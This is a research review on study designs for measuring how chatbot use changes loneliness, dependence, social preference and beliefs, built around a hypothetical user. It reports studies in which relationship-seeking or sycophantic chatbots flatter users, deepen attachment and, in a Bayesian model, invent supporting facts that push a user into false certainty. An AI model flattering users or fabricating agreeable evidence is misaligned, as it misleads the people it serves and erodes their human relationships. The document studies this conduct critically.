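Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in emotional state or general wellbeing. This is some evidence against a pure expectation effect, because people who merely gave the answers they thought were wanted would probably have claimed to be happier too. The participants also reported how many people they had interacted with each day, which is less open to wishful thinking than a feeling. A stronger test would be to ask everyone at the start what they expect to happen, and then see whether the effect appears among people who expected nothing or the opposite.

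The results of the French and American experiments are consistent, since adding AI conversations raised loneliness and taking AI away reduced it. The novelty of a new daily activity could explain the first result but is unlikely to explain the second. Both results could be explained by participants' belief that AI makes people lonely, so they are weaker evidence than they would be if participants hadn't known what they were assigned.

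#### What stopping reveals about gradual onset

Suppose Dana stops using her chatbot for two weeks and feels less lonely. This suggests that the chatbot was contributing to her loneliness in May, but it doesn't show whether the effect had built up gradually since March, appeared in the first week, or started with a single bad conversation in April.

Stopping also doesn't exactly reverse the changes that came with use. If Dana has let her calls to her sister lapse, two weeks may be too short to repair the relationship, and the experiment will then understate the effect of months of use. But a paid break is unusual, and friends ask about it, so it may make her more sociable than she was before she ever had a chatbot. In that case the experiment will overstate the effect.

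Zhao and colleagues did find one hint that effects accumulate. Abstaining reduced loneliness more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily minutes of use made no difference. This is roughly what one would expect if AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. But people were not randomly assigned to join early, and early adopters differ from latecomers in age, work and much else.

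To learn more about timing, researchers could modify the experiment by assigning people to stop for three, seven, fourteen or twenty-eight days, then surveying them weekly after they return. If loneliness falls within three days of stopping and rises within three days of starting again, the cause is probably something immediate, such as the time AI takes up. A slow fall and a slow rise would suggest that habits and relationships are the cause. However, people who have used AI for years might resume old patterns much faster than they first formed them.

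The design also leaves out the people we would most like to know about, those who depend heavily on AI. Zhao and colleagues accepted only users who were willing to give it up for $40 a week, and heavily dependent users would probably have refused.

### Following people without assigning anything

Researchers could not ethically or practically assign people to a year of heavy companion use, so to study changes that slow, they mostly have to observe what people already do. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, at four-month intervals, for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and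 30% said they had used chatbots socially, such as for companionship or advice on life decisions.

Repeated surveys make it possible to ask which change came first. The standard approach uses two equations:

lonelinessₜ₊₁ = a × lonelinessₜ + b × useₜ + noise

useₜ₊₁ = c × useₜ + d × lonelinessₜ + noise

Here t is one survey and t + 1 is the next. A positive b means people who use chatbots more are lonelier four months later than their current loneliness predicts. A positive d means lonelier people go on to use chatbots more. More elaborate versions also separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, because someone who has always been both lonely and fond of chatbots provides no evidence about whether one causes the other.

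Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. One was a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, and the other was a broader measure of social connection. The answer to whether chatbots make people lonelier depended on which one they used:

| Measure of loneliness | Did lonelier people later use chatbots more? | Were people who used chatbots more lonelier later? |
|---|---|---|
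| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant link |

A reader who saw only the first row would describe a vicious circle, in which loneliness drives people to chatbots and chatbots make them lonelier, while one who saw only the second might conclude that chatbot use is just a symptom of loneliness.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a chatbot would be unlikely to reshape it. This is plausible, and if it's right, the single question would be the better early measure of drift, because answers to it can change before a person's whole self-image does. But answers that change easily are also more sensitive to other influences, such as an illness or a bad winter. Also,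 a significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on the other don't prove that the two measures differ. The researchers would have to test that difference directly.

The timing is also less precise than the equations suggest. Each survey asked about chatbot use and isolation over the same past four months, so either could have come first within that period, and the model uses the next survey to separate them. If someone's marriage deteriorates over eight months, chatbot use may rise in the first four and isolation in the next four without either causing the other. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as break-ups and moves. People who had been through a break-up felt less socially connected four months later but did not use chatbots more, which makes break-ups an unlikely explanation for the link. No survey asks about every other possible cause, and there are many. Folk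 told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions and cautioned against calling them a spiral. He and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

Results of this kind can conflict even within a single study. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-survey study, students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more social anxiety later on, and social anxiety predicted more loneliness. The model meant to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students did not produce a stable result, so anxious students may simply value AI support more.

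The advantage of observational studies is that they are realistic and give slow changes time to appear. People use the chatbots they like, for their own reasons and for as long as they want, and researchers can follow them for a year. A well-run observational study can show that a suspected drift is common enough to be worth an experiment, or so rare that an experiment would waste money.

### Choosing a design

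| What researchers assign | Examples | Question it can answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of chatbot or conversation | Fang and colleagues | Which version is better for users? | Effects that all versions share |
| A chatbot or an alternative | Guingrich and Graziano; Li; Fréget and colleagues | What does regular use do, compared with that alternative? | Use that people seek out or can't stop |
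| Abstention | Zhao and colleagues | What changes when current users stop? | How the effect built up; people who refuse to stop |
| Nothing | Folk and Dunn | What changes together over a year of ordinary use? | Whether one change caused the other |

A company that wants to know whether a new memory feature or a warmer manner increases dependence should randomly assign users to different versions of its chatbot. It already has users, so it can include thousands of them cheaply, and it doesn't need to know whether chatbots in general are good for people. That question matters to a regulator or health service, which should pay for a study comparing chatbot use with something else.

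A budget of about $500 is too small to measure an effect of realistic size, and it's better not to try. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) shows what that budget can buy. Eleven South Koreans who relied on AI for their work received about $48 each to go without it for four working days and write at least five diary entries a day. The analysis covers ten of them. Without a comparison group, the diaries can't show how much AI had changed anyone, but they can show what people miss and whom they ask instead, which helps in writing the questions for a larger study.

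Zhao's experiment paid participants roughly $30,000 in total, going by the published rates. With the same amount, a researcher could test whether confiding in an AI gradually makes people lonelier by assigning personal conversations with an AI to people who don't yet have them. If each person who finishes costs $30, the money would pay for 1,000 people. Abstention is the wrong design for this question because it starts with people who already confide in an AI, when any gradual change may already have happened.

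Ideally, a trial would have three groups, with one confiding in an AI, one writing about the same matters in a diary and one carrying on as usual. But Zhao and colleagues found an effect of only about 0.1 standard deviations. With 333 people per group, any one comparison would have about a 44% chance of detecting an effect that small, even after adjusting for starting scores that correlate at 0.7 with final ones. Two groups of 500 raise that chance to 60%. The researcher should therefore drop the group that carries on as usual and keep the diary writers, because comparing them with the AI users can show whether the AI adds anything to a month of thinking about one's problems. Weekly surveys of both groups would show when any difference begins. A few more surveys over the following year, with no further instructions, would show whether the difference fades once people are free to stop, or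 grows among those who keep going.

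## Measuring growing dependence and the turn away from other people

A trial like that needs a weekly measure. Hours of use are the easiest choice, since phones and company servers already record them, but they are a poor guide to dependence. Dana might spend twice as long with her chatbot in May as in March because the wholesaler has a new catalogue. Or she might use it less overall but struggle to sleep without twenty minutes of it at bedtime. People who use a chatbot equally often may be enjoying themselves, looking for a little extra reassurance or relying on it to manage their emotions, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*.

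The British trial shows how much we can miss by counting only hours of use. All participants talked to an AI for five to ten minutes each weekday, so their hours barely differed. Yet those given the relationship-seeking AI were sadder when the conversations ended than those given the colder one, and more inclined to look for AI companionship in future.

Hours of use help show what AI displaces, because two extra hours at night usually come out of sleep or time with someone else. What people talk about with an AI is a better clue to dependence. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, surveyed Chinese chatbot users and found that the strength of a person's bond with an AI correlated at 0.44 with the share of their use that was emotional, but at only 0.27 with daily time. Squaring those correlations shows that emotional use could account for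 about 19% of the variation in bond strength, and daily time for about 7%.

### Asking people about the bond

To measure the bond itself, Chen and colleagues built a questionnaire, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI). They interviewed 52 people who had friendships or romances with an AI, turned what they heard into 51 statements, and kept the 20 that worked best. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The statements fall into four groups of five:

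- emotional realism, the feeling that the connection is genuine
- separation anxiety, or distress at losing contact with the AI
- emotional investment, meaning confiding in the AI and sharing daily life with it
- romantic intimacy

Among the 673 people who took the full survey, those who regarded their AI as a tool or assistant scored 2.23 on average. Those who called it a confidant scored 3.59, and those who called it a friend, partner or family member scored 4.17. The scale therefore separates kinds of users well. But everyone answered it only once, so nobody yet knows how much a score varies from month to month when the bond hasn't changed, and it would be hard to tell whether a 0.2 rise in Dana's score was drift.

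The scale also has little room at the top. The friend-and-partner group already averaged 4.17 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.39, so a bond that deepened might hardly register. Five of the twenty statements are about romance, which creates a different problem for someone like Dana. If she went up by a full point on everything else, her overall score would rise by only 0.75. Anyone using the HAABI to track change should report the four parts separately.

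Scores correlated at 0.53 with agreeing that the AI made life more meaningful, more hopeful and the like, so a high score isn't a sign of harm. The researchers dropped every reverse-worded item, the usual check for people who agree with most statements, so that habit may explain some of the correlation.

Another questionnaire, the 15-item AI Attachment Scale, comes closer to measuring a turn away from people. One part covers social substitution, or using AI in place of human contact. The others cover emotional closeness and whether people think an AI deserves moral consideration. The October 2026 editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes the scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants.

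Scales with "dependence" in their name need more care. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that researchers have adapted many of them from questionnaires about addiction to smartphones or social media, and that some may not distinguish emotional from functional dependence. For example, a programmer with a deadline and a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening could both strongly agree that they feel uneasy when the service is down, although one relies on it for work and the other for company.

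Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, often with measures that didn't match their definitions. One study that set out to examine reliance was actually about emotional bonding. Two studies can therefore both report growing dependence while measuring different things. The only safe way to choose a scale, or to compare results from two scales, is to read their questions.

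Twenty questions a week is also a lot to ask. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues relied mainly on a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which participants rated from 0 to 100 every Friday as a measure of what the researchers call separation distress. One item is noisier than twenty, but people will answer it honestly for longer, and a reader can see what it measures.

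### Setting the dose of friendliness

The usual way to make a chatbot friendlier is to write instructions telling it to be friendly. Users can undo this by asking it to behave differently, and "somewhat friendly" is hard to specify. Kirk and colleagues changed the model from the inside instead. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one point in the model:

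new activations = original activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The team generated about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one, then trained v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the distant one more likely. At λ = 0, the model (Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters) behaves as usual. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

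Before the trial, 297 people compared replies generated at different steering strengths (λ). They found that the replies became steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and stayed coherent. The team also simulated users who told the AI halfway through a conversation to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, steered models hardly changed, while models given written instructions shifted by about four points.

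The vector also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89% as the dose increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used. People given the relationship-seeking AI therefore had a companion that was both warmer and more agreeable, and the trial's results can't show which of the two they responded to.

Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender and race, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, a topic and an AI with or without memory. Half the participants discussed personal matters such as health, careers and relationships, while the rest debated government policy. Half had an AI that received summaries of their earlier conversations, while the rest started afresh each session.

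Averaged over the month, separation distress was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking AI (the two positive doses) than with the colder one (the two negative doses). The table gives other differences between randomly assigned groups, in points out of 100 except in the last row.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking AI, compared with colder AI | Personal topics, compared with policy |
|---|---|---|
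| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 | −0.06 |

The AI's manner mattered most for how people saw it, and the topic mattered most for how much they relied on it. Part of the topic effect comes from how reliance was measured. The measure included having acted on the AI's advice that week, and a debate about government policy offers little advice to act on. But the gap in reliance widened from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts widened from 4.2 to 9.3. These changes are some of the clearest drift in the trial, and the choice of questions can't easily explain them.

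The drift in separation distress is less clear. Distress rose in every group, and it rose faster at higher doses, by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. The relationship-seeking and colder groups were 1.5 units apart on average, so the gap in distress between them grew by about 0.9 points a week. That gap was already roughly 4.7 points after the first week, most of the 7.4 points it reached after the fourth.

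Most of the overall rise in sadness came in the final week, when "finished this week" meant finished for good rather than until Monday. Some people may also have been sorry that a pleasant study paying £12 an hour was ending. This doesn't undermine the comparison between doses, because every group faced the same ending, but it makes the rise weak evidence that people grow more attached week by week. A researcher could avoid the problem by scheduling a few days without the AI in the second week and again in the fifth, then comparing how much people missed it each time.

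#### More is not always more

People felt most attached to the AI at a moderate dose, around λ = 0.5. How engaging they found it, how far they saw it as a friend and how much they wanted AI companionship later also peaked there. At the highest dose, λ = 1, some people may have found the displays of emotion and claims of lived experience off-putting.

A developer who makes an effusive chatbot less warm could therefore make users more attached to it. A test comparing only the warmest version with the coldest would also understate the effect of a moderately warm one. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, and the median 2025 model scored 0.28, between the steered Llama's default manner and the peak. However, another language model assigned these scores by reading replies to test messages, and a newer model at 0.28 might affect people differently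 from a steered Llama.

#### Wanting and liking

A smoker may crave the tenth cigarette of the day more than the first but enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split between wanting and liking in people's relationships with AI by calculating a slope for each measure in each person. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people rated the AI each day, and wanting by their separation distress each week.

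| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Wanting rose** | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| **Wanting fell** | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The figure most likely to make headlines is the 23% of people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, but it is less striking than it sounds. The classification uses only the direction of each slope, so a person whose liking fell very slightly counts the same as one who came to find the AI tedious. Wanting rose for 68% of people, partly because of that last Friday, while liking fell for 41%. If the two were independent, 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would be in this group by chance. The actual figure is lower because wanting and liking mostly moved together.

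The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. It uses a figure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

For every 23 people given the relationship-seeking AI rather than the colder one, one more showed the pattern of rising wanting and falling liking, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The figure was also one more in every 23 for people who discussed personal topics rather than policy debates. The combination most like real AI companionship was a relationship-seeking AI and personal topics. Compared with a colder AI and policy debates, one more person in every 11 showed the pattern, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

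"Harm" here means a pair of slopes over four weeks, and nobody checked whether the people counted as harmed had trouble stopping. The first of these results also depends on a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which looks for an effect in only one direction and so needs less evidence. Liking also had further to fall in the relationship-seeking group, where the AI started out 11 points more engaging and then lost some of its novelty. Some of the extra cases may be people who got bored of the AI at about the time they learned they would lose it. The one-in-11 figure has stronger statistical support, but the same doubt applies to it.

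The average trends point towards people wanting the AI without getting much reward from it. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with higher doses, while people became sadder to lose the AI.

#### A chance to say goodbye

Questionnaires are limited because people give up nothing by agreeing with a statement. So at the end of the trial, Kirk and colleagues told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. The pay was fixed, so anyone who stayed gave up their own time. Still, 44% said goodbye. They had averaged 66 on separation distress, compared with 36 among those who left, which is some evidence that the weekly question measures a feeling people act on.

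Saying goodbye was an imperfect measure of attachment, though. People said goodbye most often to moderately relationship-seeking AI, but the rate was also raised for the coldest version, so the relationship-seeking and colder groups did not differ significantly overall. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest AI, 16% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses, perhaps because they had hoped for a kinder farewell.

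Some people will also say goodbye to anything that talks. To estimate how many, the team ran a second study in which 1,506 other people had a single session with the AI and the same choice at the end. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye after one session, compared with 44% after a month. So more than half of those who said goodbye after a month might have done so on the first day.

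In this comparison, people were not randomly assigned to have one session or twenty. The two studies recruited from the same pool, but people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be fonder of chatbots to begin with. The same caution applies to the finding that people wanted future companionship more after a month than after one session. In addition, the monthly group answered on the day of their last conversation, while the others answered a month after their only one, so the difference could reflect how recently they had talked to an AI as much as how often.

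In a behavioural test that measures dependence more directly, researchers could ask each person, at the start and end of a trial, for the smallest payment they would accept to go a week without the AI. They could then hold a few randomly chosen people to their answers, to discourage exaggeration. If the amount rises more in one group than in another, people in the first group have come to find the AI harder to give up.

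#### No gain in wellbeing, and little effect of memory

Whether growing attachment to an AI is a concern may depend on whether the AI does people good. Participants felt slightly better after each conversation with the relationship-seeking AI than after one with the colder version, but this advantage shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general wellbeing. The estimated difference was zero for emotional health (±0.05 standard deviations) and 0.04 for social health (±0.06).

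These are strong null results, because the margins rule out differences of much more than 0.1. However, they cover only the AI's manner, and everyone in the comparison talked to an AI. Emotional health was slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, among people who discussed personal matters than among those who debated policy. This is consistent with the trial by Fréget and colleagues in France, where people asked to have daily personal conversations with an AI ended the month lonelier than those who carried on as usual.

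The two groups could differ because personal conversations did harm or because policy debates did good. Compared with people who had only one session, those who debated policy for a month were better off, and those who discussed personal matters were no different. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations were more a missed opportunity than a harm. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on the comparison with the one-session group, and that comparison was not randomised.

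Memory had surprisingly little effect. It made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, or to their wellbeing, and it moved them only 3 points towards seeing the AI as a friend. People did notice the memory, since those whose AI had it averaged 84 out of 100 when asked whether the AI remembered earlier conversations, and the others averaged 33. Even without memory, people rated the relationship-seeking AI 13 points more personalised than the colder one, so a warm manner may create some of the same impression as memory.

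The DeepMind experiment described earlier also found no clear effect of memory on closeness. Neither study lasted long enough for a chatbot to learn as much about a user as Dana's has by late May, and summaries of ten-minute chats on assigned topics may affect closeness less than knowledge of a real quarrel with a sister. Still, both results are evidence against the assumption that memory drives attachment.

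### When the AI starts to rival friends

Dependence on an AI and withdrawal from people can occur separately, so a study has to measure both. Someone can become attached to a chatbot and still see friends as often as before, or stop calling friends without caring much for the chatbot.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did this over three weeks with 1,364 American adults. They also separated agreement from warmth, which the steering vector had mixed together. Three groups talked to GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone, but one version agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views. A fourth group had no AI. The AI groups had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas in which agreement could do damage, such as whether to end a friendship or refuse someone help. The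 AI kept no memory between conversations.

Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their AI and from close friends and family. They usually favoured friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (about 0.19 standard deviations) with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family.

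The shift toward asking the AI appeared early and then persisted, although Ibrahim and colleagues' wording, that people "became" nearly as likely to ask the AI, suggests a gradual change. It resembles the early jump in seeing an AI as a friend in the British trial. There is also no exact baseline, because the starting survey asked about chatbots in general and the weekly surveys asked about the person's own chatbot. Random assignment still makes the difference between groups credible, and adjusting for the imperfect baseline did not change the conclusion.

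People who used the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral AI. They did not report spending less time with others. With about 340 people per group, the study could have missed a small drop in time, but the data showed no sign of one. The difference in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had preregistered it as an exploratory analysis rather than a main test. The result should be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

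The proposed explanation is that an AI that understands you without effort makes friends seem like hard work. People who used the neutral AI felt better understood by other people than by the AI, but the sycophantic AI reduced this gap from 0.56 points to 0.13. Those for whom it shrank most tended to be the least satisfied. However, the experiment didn't control how understood people felt, so the causation could run the other way. People who were let down by a friend that week may have warmed to the AI as a result.

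A separate experiment supports part of the explanation. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people predicted how it would go if they raised the same problem with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Dana's calls to her sister could lapse this way without any falling-out, because by the evening she would feel finished with the subject.

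The British and American trials had conflicting results on one measure, how far participants felt understood by the AI. This feeling declined from week to week in the British trial and grew in the American one, fastest with the sycophantic version. The trials used different models, half of the British participants were debating policy, and the Americans answered after each conversation instead of once a week. Any of these differences might be responsible. Until the cause is known, it would be rash to treat a decline in feeling understood as a normal stage in relationships with AI.

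#### Did a month of personal talks cut preference for people?

Shi and colleagues make the bolder claim that 28 days of personal conversations with ChatGPT led to a 10.3% fall in preference for human support and an 11.6% rise in preference for AI. Both figures are changes from the start of the month to the end within the group assigned to personal topics, not differences between groups. Taken alone, they could reflect a month of news about AI, or people new to ChatGPT discovering that it writes kindly.

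The trial randomly assigned conversation topics, so comparing the personal and non-personal groups would rule this out. Shi and colleagues describe the change in the non-personal group as negligible, so subtracting it would leave most of the 10.3% and 11.6%. They don't report or test this difference. They also don't specify whether the percentages are points on a scale or shares of the starting value.

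A rough calculation suggests that the difference would be statistically significant. With about 327 people per topic, a ten-point difference between two groups on a 100-point scale could plausibly be chance only if individual changes had a standard deviation of about 65 points. For that to happen, a great many people would have to swing from one end of the scale to the other within a month. The British trial provides independent support. It directly compared randomly assigned groups, adjusting for starting intentions, and found that personal topics raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points.

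So the claim is probably right about the direction and roughly right about the size, as long as it refers to the topics people discuss with an AI and not to AI use in general. But a change in preference doesn't mean that people confided less in their friends. The same trial found no significant difference between topics in how much people socialised, and Ibrahim and colleagues also found a shift in preference without a drop in time spent with others. Perhaps preferences change first and behaviour follows after several months, or people may start confiding in the AI while still confiding in the same people as before. Both trials were too short to show which of these happens.

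### Is it addiction?

Some psychiatrists would call extreme dependence on a chatbot addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, describe a 30-year-old software developer, unhappy in her marriage and caring for an often-ill toddler, who began confiding in a chatbot. Over several months her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she talked less to her husband. She felt better for it at first, but eventually became convinced that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's replies. She recovered over some weeks with antipsychotic medication, sleep, therapy and less time with the chatbot.

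Treuer and Incze see the signs of a behavioural addiction here, similar to gambling. In such an addiction, an activity comes to dominate someone's life, takes up more and more time, becomes hard to control and causes distress when it stops. But they present only one case, which they acknowledge can't establish the cause. The woman was sleeping badly and under great strain, and her growing use of the chatbot may have been an early symptom of her illness.

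Many users describe themselves as addicted to chatbots. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries and distinguished escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes", where people can't stop asking questions. People who post about being addicted are not typical users, so the entries can't show how common addiction is. They do show a gap in the measures above, since a scale about emotional bonds would miss somebody who stays up until four in the morning asking about ancient Rome but feels nothing for the chatbot.

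Some object that such bonds are neither true attachment nor addiction. In psychology, attachment is a bond with someone who can offer comfort and safety, as a parent does for a child, and a chatbot has no commitment to anybody. Chen and colleagues built their scale from interviews partly because they think a theory about conscious human partners fits AI imperfectly. *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, instead presents attachment theory as a good explanation of these bonds. A user who turns to a chatbot when frightened and misses it when it's gone does behave as the theory describes.

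Users' distress at losing an AI companion is real, but it is ambiguous evidence of addiction. When the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay, users reported grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens to withdrawal "even if not clinically diagnosable". People also grieve when a friend moves abroad, so grief alone does not show addiction. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of how people respond to losing an AI companion, concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI as a clinical disorder.

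The British results give the objection some support. With most addictive substances and activities, a bigger dose produces more dependence, but attachment to the AI fell at the highest dose. Severe addiction also involves carrying on despite serious harm, and Kirk and colleagues found no harm to wellbeing from the relationship-seeking AI. They think displacement may describe their results better, meaning that the AI takes time from healthier activities, as heavy phone use can.

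If the objection is right, the trial results still stand. People randomly given a relationship-seeking AI were 6 points sadder when the conversations ended, and a sycophantic AI brought people closer to preferring it over their friends for advice. The objection would remove only the claims that the word "addiction" adds: that use will escalate without treatment, that abstinence is the cure, or that 23% of users are on their way to a disorder. None of these studies tested those claims. A careful report would give the wording of the question and the size of the difference, and leave diagnosis to studies that examine patients.

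The weaker claim that people become dependent, meaning that they find the AI hard to give up, doesn't require a diagnosis, but there is less evidence for it than the scales suggest. The American abstention experiment came closest to testing it, but probably lost the most dependent users before it began. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes examining whether people can adapt when a particular AI changes or disappears, and whether failing to adapt predicts lasting distress or trouble in daily life. The British trial could have tested this, because more than 1,800 people lost their AI after a month of daily conversations, but their participation ended with the goodbye. Researchers could have sent them a short survey two weeks later to find out whether they still missed the AI, how they were sleeping and whether they had found another.

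## Measuring changes in what users believe

By late May, Dana is certain that her colleague is working against her. A researcher tracking that belief would do better to ask her every week how likely she thinks it is, from 0% to 100%, than how strongly she agrees with it, because a change from 60% to 90% has a definite meaning. "Strongly agree" might mean that she is 70% sure and furious, or 99% sure and calm.

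Dana and a researcher can't check her colleague's motives directly, but they can check predictions that follow from her belief about them, such as whether he will leave her out of the next supplier meeting. If she keeps giving such events an 80% chance and they happen 30% of the time, her view of him is too negative. A study should also include questions with known answers on subjects that people discuss with the chatbot, such as medicine or tenancy law. Each survey needs new questions of similar difficulty, so that people can't improve just by remembering the old ones.

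The Brier score is a standard way to grade such answers:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability a person gives to the answer they chose, and o is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. People get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe, so researchers can pay for good scores without encouraging anyone to exaggerate. Suppose Dana answers ten questions in March and ten in May:

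| | Right answers | Confidence in each | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.24 |
| May, if she is only surer | 6 of 10 | 90% | 0.33 |
| May, if she is surer and better informed | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.09 |

In the middle row she has learned nothing and now scores worse than someone who answers 50% to everything. Counting only right answers would have shown no change there, and recording only confidence would not have distinguished the two versions of May. It helps to report accuracy and confidence separately as well as the combined score.

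People can also become surer of themselves for reasons unrelated to AI, so the survey should include some topics they have never discussed with the chatbot. If Dana's confidence rises by 12 points on topics she discussed and by 4 on the others, the 8-point difference is a better estimate of the conversations' effect than the full 12. The estimate can still be off because people bring up topics that are already on their minds, and their confidence on those might have risen anyway. Assigning topics at random from a list solves this problem. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues measured everyone's competence in both emotional and political matters before and after the month, although each person discussed only one of the two.

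### Drift or good reasons?

A belief can also change because the chatbot gave someone good reasons to change it. If the correct answer is known, researchers can check whether people's beliefs became more accurate. Otherwise, they can compare how people with different starting views moved. Good evidence usually brings people who start on opposite sides closer together. If everyone becomes surer of what they already thought, the chatbot is probably repeating their own views back to them. Opposite movements cancel out in an average, so researchers should record which way each person leaned at the start.

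Researchers can also keep the arguments the same and vary only the chatbot's manner. A warm tone is not evidence about a colleague's motives, for example, so if a user's belief about those motives changes with the tone, something other than evidence changed it.

### How agreement can mislead a rational person

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, worked out how a flattering chatbot would affect a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told. "Bayesian" means that she revises her probabilities by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. The model contains no human data. It has these parts, with Dana as the user and a colleague who is in fact harmless:

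- H is the true state of affairs (he is working against her, or he isn't).
- p is Dana's probability that he is.
- D is a fact bearing on the question. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
- k is the number of facts the chatbot can choose from in each round, which is two in the simulations.
- π is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic.

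In each round, Dana voices an opinion picked at random in proportion to her belief, so at p = 0.7 she accuses her colleague seven times out of ten. The chatbot then draws its two facts. When it replies impartially, it reports one of them at random. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the opinion Dana just voiced, making it up if necessary. Dana updates her belief after each reply, at first naively assuming every reply is impartial.

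An accusing fact is 1.5 times as likely if the colleague is guilty as if he is innocent (0.6 ÷ 0.4). Each accusing reply therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, one accusing reply takes her to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and a second takes her to 2.25 to 1, or 69%. The chance that the next reply accuses him is:

chance = π × p + (1 − π) × 0.4

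| Accusing replies so far, without a reassuring one | Dana's belief (p) | Next reply accuses, impartial chatbot (π = 0) | Next reply accuses, sycophantic chatbot (π = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| 2 | 69% | 40% | 63% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 70% |
| 12 | 99% | 40% | 87% |

With the impartial chatbot, the chance that a round moves Dana away from the truth stays at 40%, so an unlucky run tends to correct itself. With the sycophantic one, that chance passes 50% as soon as she is more than 52.5% sure of the false claim, and from then on her error tends to grow. The chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything. If the first few replies she got had happened to be reassuring, the same loop would have made her certain of the truth.

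Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This was very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common even at π = 0.1, and happened in half of the conversations at π = 1. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled simulated users, but less often than the sycophantic one at every level of π.

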